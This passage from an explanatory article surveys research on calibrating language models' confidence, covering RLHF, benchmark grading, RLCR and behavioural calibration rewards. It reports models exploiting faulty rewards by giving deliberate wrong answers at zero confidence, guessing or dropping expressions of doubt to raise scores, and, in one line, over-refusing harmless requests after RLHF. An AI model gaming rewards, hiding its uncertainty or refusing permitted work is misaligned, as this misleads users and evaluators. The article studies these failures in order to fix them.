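However, these judges received the answer as well as the question. If LLaMA-2 answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge that knows the capital is Canberra can mark the answer wrong without knowing anything about LLaMA-2. Mistral may have won because it knew more facts, which wouldn't show that LLaMA-2 lacked self-knowledge.

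In another test, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so that only the questions could help predict the marks. Judges trained on this data did about as well as the probe but significantly worse than judges trained on the real answers. Question difficulty therefore explained a large part of the judges' success, and the content of the answers explained some of the rest.

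The arithmetic experiment points the same way. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with a simple formula based on the type of sum, the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 did clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.127 compared with 0.177. On questions with several right answers, the scores were almost identical (0.290 and 0.297). (GPT-3's scores in this comparison differ from those in the paper's main results.)

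Some of the interpretability evidence is harder to explain by difficulty. A song released after a model's training ended may be familiar to millions of people, yet the features that Ferrando and colleagues found tended to mark it as unknown. These features may simply respond to names that were rare in the training text, but that would still be useful self-knowledge, since that text largely determines what the model knows.

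Tests of refusal often can't show whether a model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know. For example, *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on examples that match a model's knowledge, uses questions with false premises or invented concepts. A model could decline all of these by spotting nonsense, even if it can't tell which real facts it lacks.

### Would another model's labels do?

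If difficulty explains most of the skill, a developer might be able to reuse labels made for a different model. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and 50 of those are the same. Labels made for the first model would teach the second to decline 10 questions it could answer and to answer 10 that it couldn't. The other 80 labels would be right, so the second model could learn a good deal from them, but nothing about where it differs from the first. Reused labels would be much worse if one model knew capitals and the other knew populations.

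Borrowed labels could also make a model's confidence too high or too low overall, which AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose the same questions are hard for two models, but one answers 80% of all the questions correctly and the other 40%. Confidence levels learned from the stronger model's grades would rank the weaker model's answers well but be about 40 percentage points too high on average. The comparison between Mistral and LLaMA-2 used AUROC, so it shows that discrimination can carry over between models, but not that calibration can.

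Correcting a model's overall level of confidence takes far less feedback than labelling a whole training set. A developer who marks 100 randomly chosen answers to one kind of question can usually estimate the model's accuracy on such questions to within about 10 percentage points. But the answers have to come from the model itself, and they will reveal little about which facts it lacks.

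## When does feedback make a model overconfident?

Grading a model's own answers can also make its calibration worse. The best-known example is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the error rose to 0.074. Both figures cover all four options for each question, not only the chosen answer.

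The same post-training greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5. So post-training can make a model more truthful on one test while making its probabilities less accurate on another.

Kadavath and colleagues had found similar miscalibration in 2022, in an Anthropic model trained with human feedback. They largely corrected it by dividing the model's log-probabilities by 2.5 on every test and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. With two options, this turns 95% into about 76% and 99% into about 86%, but it never changes which option is most probable. The training had therefore mostly exaggerated the model's preferences without erasing the information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration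 that this adjustment couldn't correct.

Training a model to maximise reward exaggerates its preferences. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model chooses A with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Training on the reward therefore pushes the model towards choosing A every time, whereas log loss would be lowest at *q* = 0.6, the actual chance that A is right. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

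Always choosing A is sensible if the model has to answer, but its probabilities no longer show that A is doubtful. Its stated confidence may still show this. *Just Ask for Calibration*, a study of five chatbots, reports that in 2023, GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration most. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning on instructions significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF afterwards made little difference. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3 4B, where supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO made confidence less reliable. DPO versions were also the worst calibrated of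 those compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), as in the Mistral comparison described earlier.

The models' starting points may explain some of the disagreement, because a model that fine-tuning has already made overconfident has less calibration to lose. The examples also matter, since the 2023 study found that poorly matched synthetic ones did more harm.

### Do raters dislike doubt?

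In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of overconfident language in each of these steps.

They first put 284 MMLU questions to nine publicly available models from 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, using 49 prompts. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. With prompts that asked for reasoning, a level of certainty or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed doubt 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models' wording gave some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the answers that expressed certainty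 were wrong.

In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a supervised version produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF produced more expressions of certainty. LLaMA-2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, although the chat versions had received both supervised training and RLHF.

The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities with answers phrased in 30 common ways, such as "I think it's". They also counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the pairs of texts used to train the model. The table shows the results.

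| Wording | Average score from the reward model | Share of preferred texts containing it | Share of rejected texts containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Certainty | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubt | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The raters had a small bias against expressions of doubt, but they did not prefer expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the texts they rejected. Plain statements did better than both.

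Raters may have rejected more of the answers that expressed doubt because those answers were less accurate, not because of their wording. In the researchers' own test, such answers were wrong more often. But a reward model that learns to give low scores to "I think" may do so even when the doubt is justified. The chatbot can then raise its score by leaving out those words, without improving the answer.

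Leaving out expressions of doubt matters because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of a chatbot's answers to difficult questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on about 90% of plain answers, about the same as for answers that expressed certainty, but on only about 10% of answers that expressed doubt.

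Overconfidence also did lasting harm to people's choices in a game where they found out after each round whether they had been right to rely on the chatbot. One group of 25 saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and another saw five right answers expressed with doubt. In the rounds where the chatbot's wording matched its accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%.

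Raters may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model trained this way may adjust its confidence to suit the user's beliefs. But in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), two passes of training that deliberately rewarded agreement raised Qwen3 8B's calibration error by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38). Longer training might have a larger effect, but this result doesn't support the "collapse" in the title.

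Human feedback can also make a model express too much doubt. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its models sometimes hedged excessively or refused harmless requests after RLHF. The effect depends on the raters' preferences and instructions.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers can avoid raters' biases by having a program compare each answer with a known solution. But if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

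Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Some answer must be right, so at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Even for the woman whose birthday never appeared in the training text, guessing any date earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first outputs "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10% right. The first model scores 60 with no errors, and the second scores 64 with 36 errors. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy will rank the second model higher.

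The same thing happens when this grading supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. If a model tries a question many times, some guesses will earn a point, but admissions of ignorance never will. Training will then make guesses more common and admissions rarer, even if the model's probabilities show that it is guessing.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench (a test of fixing software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses from 1 to 10. Judging by its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up details. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they may accept some wrong answers.

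Giving a model a search engine doesn't change these incentives, because the model is still rewarded for guessing when the search fails. They argue that adding another hallucination test wouldn't change the incentives either if developers continue to compete mainly on accuracy.

This part of the argument concerns developers' incentives, and the preprint contains no experiment showing that changing a benchmark's scoring would change the models. The effect is easiest to predict when the training reward uses the same scoring. When developers only use a benchmark to compare finished models, the effect depends on how much its scores influence their decisions.

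### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose, introduced earlier, is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence target stated in the question. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. For a 75% target, the preprint gives a penalty of 2 instead of 3, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

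The table shows the expected score from answering at different levels of confidence.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | 10% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Some human exams have used penalties like these, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt them and state them in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely answers when unsure will do better under some penalties, and a model that often does will do better under others. Stating the penalty means a single model can do well under all of them by changing when it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. Researchers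 can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates under different penalties, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

A single confidence target tests only whether a model's confidence is on the correct side of that target. If a model is 95% confident in answers that have a 60% chance of being right, it loses nothing with a target of 50%, because it should answer at either confidence level. With a target of 75%, it would answer when it shouldn't and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. With a target of 90%, it would lose an average of 3. Using several targets would therefore detect much more of the model's miscalibration.

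Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the scheme. It treats all errors as equally serious, so a biography with one false detail counts the same as one with ten. It has only three categories of response, although a model can express uncertainty in other ways, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user what they meant. If someone asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" may be more useful than either a guessed date or "I don't know". The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that harm varies with the user and the task.

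Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest a compatible but less disruptive change, which is to keep the current scoring and publish a calibration score beside each accuracy score. Most benchmarks can already mark answers right or wrong, so researchers would only need to record the model's confidence as well. The calibration scores would make overconfidence visible, but a model that guesses would still come first on accuracy.

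### Learning only from successes

Developers can also train a model to reason by having it imitate its own successful attempts. In a method called STaR, the model attempts a set of problems and a program checks the answers. The developer fine-tunes the model only on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeats the process with the new model.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiCaR* that training a model only on its own successful solutions, as STaR does, makes it overconfident. STaR still uses log loss, but if 30 of a model's 100 attempts succeed, the model is trained only on those 30. Every line of reasoning in that data leads to a right answer, so the data doesn't show how often similar reasoning fails.

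Their remedy, also called EpiCaR, keeps the failed attempts for a second task. The model learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one of its own solutions is correct. They tested both methods on six models using MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

| Model | Calibration error, original | After STaR | After EpiCaR | AUROC, original | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
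|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

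These results are much more mixed than one would expect from the argument. STaR increased calibration error in only three of the six models, and the increase was large only in Qwen3 4B. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved in four of the six.

Qwen3 4B's results on GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems, complicate the argument further. STaR reduced the model's calibration error there from 0.364 to 0.099. The original model must have been mostly underconfident on these problems, because it was right 85% of the time and so couldn't have been overconfident by 36 points on average. STaR may simply have raised the model's confidence on both sets, which would make it overconfident on MATH, where it was right only 43% of the time after training, and better calibrated on GSM8K, where it was right 86% of the time.

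EpiCaR improved discrimination on MATH in all six models, so the models seem to have learned something from the failed attempts about which solutions to trust. But calibration improved in only three and got worse in the other three. Yeom and colleagues suggest that their method trains a model to separate right solutions from wrong ones without directly matching its confidence to its accuracy. The labels can also go out of date as training changes the model, and the model's success rate may differ on new problems.

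### How do released models compare?

Developers rarely publish the measurements that would show whether their training has damaged calibration. For a September 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. The 2023 report on GPT-4 included one, but later reports did not. The two researchers describe their review as an illustration rather than a complete survey, so they may have missed some cases.

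Outside tests show that released models aren't always overconfident. Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs model evaluations, tested how several OpenAI reasoning models, including o3 (2025), stated their confidence on GSM8K. The test is undated. When the prompt also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3 was right 96.9% of the time but gave an average confidence of 90%. Asking for the explanation reduced o3's calibration error from 24% to 9%, mostly by eliminating answers with a stated confidence below 50%. Since a small change in wording can have such a large effect, any single measurement of stated confidence may be unreliable.

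There is more evidence on how often models decline to answer. In OpenAI's September 2025 summary of their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last row of the table applies the penalty for a 50% confidence target to their figures.

| Result per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
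| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, answered more questions correctly but made almost three times as many errors. The newer model gave nearly as many right answers while declining more than half of the questions, so it must have been fairly good at choosing which ones to decline. OpenAI picked this example and the models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from it which change in training made the difference.

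Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, penalizes wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Live in the Future, a technology site, listed rates in spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It gave GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, so out of 100 questions the model got about 57 right, got 37 wrong and declined 6. These figures are secondhand, and the companies have released newer models since.

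GPT-5.5 also had the highest score of the three on Artificial Analysis's general ability index, so even a strong model may very rarely decline questions it can't answer correctly. But its hallucination rate doesn't show whether it was badly calibrated, because how often a model declines also depends on its threshold for answering.

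## Which feedback teaches a model calibrated confidence?

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because it ignores how confident the model was. One way to fix this is to have the model state its confidence in each answer and base the reward on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with the answer, and ends with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

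*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

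For any given answer, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. The average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, a model gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%.

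The reward teaches a model to state low confidence when it guesses, rather than to decline to answer. If the model guesses the birthday of a woman who never appeared in its training text and states a confidence of 1/365, it receives a reward of almost exactly zero. A developer can then use the stated confidence to decide which answers to show.

The first part of the reward is essential. Without it, the best expected score for an answer with probability *p* of being right is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made accurate and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its Brier score was perfect.

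### When a wrong answer pays

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and it calibrates base models well. But if it replaces the Brier score alongside a reward for being right, a surely wrong answer can get a higher expected reward than one that may be right. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which the table shows. This is 0 for a surely wrong answer and 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right.

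| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Log loss | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

With log loss, an honest attempt scores better than a deliberate error only if it has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Pretraining doesn't have this loophole because the text determines which word the model has to predict, so the model can't choose an easier one.

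*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for the loophole. Suppose a right answer stated with confidence *q* earns *f*(*q*) and a wrong one earns *g*(*q*), where *f* rises and *g* falls with *q*, and honesty gives the best expected reward. If an honest model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward changes with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), which is smallest near *p* = 0. An answer more likely to be right therefore never has a lower expected reward, provided that a right answer stated at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. In RLCR, both earn 0. Doubling the Brier penalty makes the right answer earn −1 and the wrong one 0, so the reward fails the test. Log loss also fails, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as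 its stated confidence approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards on maths problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. In a modified version, they removed two of the paragraphs at random, which made some questions very hard to answer. The table shows how often the trained model was right.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
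|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Log loss | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

On the modified HotpotQA, both faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on hard questions, where deliberate errors increase the reward most. Some responses just said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But training doesn't always teach a model to exploit a faulty reward. On the hard BigMath problems, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, although the model would have received more reward by giving up on many of them.

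Damani and colleagues also found that log loss can reward invalid answers. In a toy task where the model had to predict a random draw from five options, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%. Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed normal when they reduced the weight of the log loss to about a fifth, since the model then gains from giving an invalid answer only when its confidence in a real one is below 0.5%.

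A reward that passes the test doesn't guarantee calibration either. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards that all favour honesty but differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Models were generally more overconfident when trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence lightly. One reward that also passes the test penalized confident errors very heavily, and the model trained with it got only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right.

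### Inside and outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. They compared RLCR with the same training using a reward based only on whether the answer was right, and with a second model of the same size that learned to judge the first model's answers from examples marked right or wrong. They tested each method on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

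| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
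| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration holds for the six other sets. On HotpotQA itself, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed close to 100%. (These figures cover stated confidence, which is poor in base models even when their probabilities are well calibrated.)

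RLCR reduced the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement could have come from correcting the overall level of confidence. The same was true of people trained with feedback, but RLCR also improved discrimination, while the training people received mostly didn't.

On datasets other than HotpotQA, RLCR still had an average calibration error of 0.21, and results varied widely between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards looked well calibrated only because it nearly always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%.

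A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems. On maths tests, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, and their accuracy was almost the same. The separate judge matched RLCR's calibration and was better at ranking answers (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). On other subjects, RLCR's error was 0.25 and the judge's was 0.33. RLCR worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3 8B, where it reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

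The reward contributed much more to the improvement than the prompt to discuss doubts in writing. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to include one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR scores only the answer the model gives, so the model's confidence in different answers can be contradictory. If it names Tuesday with 70% confidence in one attempt and Wednesday with 70% in the next, at least one of those figures is too high. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidence in competing answers added up to about 100%, but on other sets the total was often higher. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) therefore have the model list several answers at once, each with its own confidence, and average the Brier penalties. If only one answer can be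 right, a further reward keeps the total at or below 100%. They report better calibration for the whole set of answers. On a set of medical cases with three diagnoses per case, the lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate RLCR attempts. However, the first diagnosis was right less often (43%, compared with 55%).

### Averaging over every penalty

Kalai and colleagues' test scoring, which sets a threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, can also serve as a training reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this at ByteDance with Qwen3 4B in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each maths problem, they drew *t* at random between 0 and 1 and stated the penalty in the prompt.

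It didn't work. The model declined about as often at every threshold, and too often even at 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties probably contributed, since a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 99%, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A model that hasn't learned to use the threshold therefore does best by declining every question.

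Their solution was to have the model state a confidence *q* and work out how it would have scored at every threshold, assuming that it answers whenever *q* is at least *t*. They first rescaled the points so that a right answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 2*t* − 1. This keeps the penalties finite and doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer then earns

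*q* + ∫ (2*t* − 1) d*t* = *q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*q* − *q*²

where the integral runs from *q* to 1 and covers the thresholds at which the model would have declined. A wrong answer earns −*q* + (*q* − *q*²) = −*q*². These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. Stating an honest confidence is the best strategy for a model that will take an exam without knowing the penalty in advance.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The table compares it with other versions of the same model and with two much larger models that they simply asked for a confidence. (Both of the larger models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.)

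| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Averaged-threshold reward | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, critic's estimate | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The critic is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods use to predict the reward. Because it learns from the outcome of each attempt, its prediction works as a confidence estimate even though the model itself never learns to state one. The critic's estimate was the best calibrated of all on these problems.

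The small model was better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily mean it estimates its own reliability better. The two models got different problems wrong, and a weak model's failures may be easier to spot. The small model had also trained on maths with this reward, while GPT-5 only received a prompt.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model, which had trained only on maths, on SimpleQA's factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some ability to recognise doubtful answers carried over. Calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is a big improvement. But the model was right only 6% of the time, so with an error of 0.46 its average confidence must have been around 50%. A model that always stated 6% would have been far better calibrated. They conclude that calibration is a skill that doesn't depend on factual knowledge, but the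 level of confidence that suited maths was too high for these questions.

They then extended the method to the steps of a solution, even though only the final answer was graded. The model gave each step its own confidence, and the reward used the lowest of these as the confidence in the whole solution. Multiplying them worked less well, because ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole, so the model can give a wrong solution suitably low confidence while remaining fairly confident in every step. When the reward used the lowest confidence, the AUROC for individual steps, measured against GPT-5's judgments, rose from 0.62 to 0.79, which helps a reader see which part of an answer to check.

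*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares RLCR and behavioural calibration on the same models, trained on the same maths problems. With Qwen3 8B, the calibration error on other subjects was 0.48 after ordinary training, 0.31 after behavioural calibration and 0.22 after RLCR. The paper's own method, which also penalizes the model for expressing confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong, reduced the error to 0.17. RLCR lowered maths accuracy by less than a point in Qwen3 8B and by about two points in Qwen2.5 7B. But in a Llama model already trained on another model's reasoning, accuracy was 52% with RLCR and 59% with ordinary training. Rewarding honest confidence can therefore apparently reduce accuracy in training, even though the reward formula doesn't require that trade-off.

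### Rewards that depend on someone else

A model's reward can depend on whether its bluffing misleads someone. In *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma 2 model through a game played by three copies of it. One copy receives a question but cannot search. It asks the other two, one of which can search Wikipedia and the other a database of medical papers. Each helper can search or rely on memory, and marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. The first copy then gives a final answer. The reward depends on how well that answer matches the correct one, with a small penalty for each search, and no copy is rewarded directly for hedging.

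Suppose the question is medical. If they search, the helper with the medical database is right 90% of the time and the helper with Wikipedia is right 40% of the time. Either is right 30% of the time if it guesses. If the first helper searches and answers confidently while the second guesses and hedges, the asker uses the confident answer and is right 90% of the time. If the second helper also searches and answers confidently, the asker has to choose between them at random and is right only 65% of the time. The second helper therefore does best by hedging, even though all helpers receive the same reward for the group's success.

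Eisenstein and colleagues prove, for a simplified game where players either search and answer or guess and hedge, that this works only when the players' sources differ enough in accuracy. With these numbers and a search cost of 0.05, the arrangement above is the only stable one. If searching Wikipedia gave the right answer 85% of the time, there would be a second stable arrangement, in which the Wikipedia helper answers and the medical one hedges. A hedge would then no longer show which helper had the better source.

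The simplified game also assumes that the asker trusts answers more than hedges and that helpers never guess confidently. In the real game, the model had to learn this behaviour, though pretraining had presumably given it some idea of what "hedge" means. The training method favoured strategies that worked on average. For each question, the researchers grouped the attempts by their sequence of actions, chose the sequence with the highest average reward, and trained the model to imitate its best example. The model therefore isn't trained to imitate a confident guess that happens to be right once in five attempts if another strategy works more reliably.

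The model trained with its partners on biomedical questions and on questions about people and things of varying fame, and was then tested alone. It had become much better at deciding when to search, and its hedges matched its accuracy more closely. Both improvements carried over to two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, one mostly about well-known subjects and the other about more obscure ones.

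In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band, Xuechen Li, Tengyu Ma and Tatsunori Hashimoto trained a model with a reward based on a simulated reader's forecasts. The model writes a passage on a topic, and the reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. A proper scoring rule grades the forecast, so the model earns a high reward if its passage leads the reader to sensible probabilities.

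Scoring a passage by the log loss of a reader's forecast can reward a partial answer that ordinary grading can't. Suppose a woman was born on 12 October and a reader has to forecast her birthday. If the passage says only "sometime in autumn", the reader can spread its probability over about 91 days, for a log loss of 4.5. With no information, the loss would be 5.9. If the passage confidently gives 7 March and the reader assigns that date 99% probability, the loss is about 10.5.

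Band and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on passages containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance", then applied this reward. With both simulated and human readers, the resulting model was much better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies. But the method depends on the simulated reader interpreting words as people do. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 90% and people take it to mean 70%, the model will learn to use the word in a way that misleads people.

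### Learning from events

Besides learning from an answer key, a model can forecast whether something will happen and learn from the outcome, as a weather forecaster does. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, together with news headlines. They report that it became about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and better calibrated.

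Each question about the future gives only one noisy outcome. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 100% will usually score better than one of 70%, but it loses heavily in the other 30% of cases, so the 70% forecast scores better on average. Some training methods accidentally remove the difference in size between the frequent small gains and the rarer heavy losses. GRPO, a common method, compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences between their rewards by the spread of those rewards.

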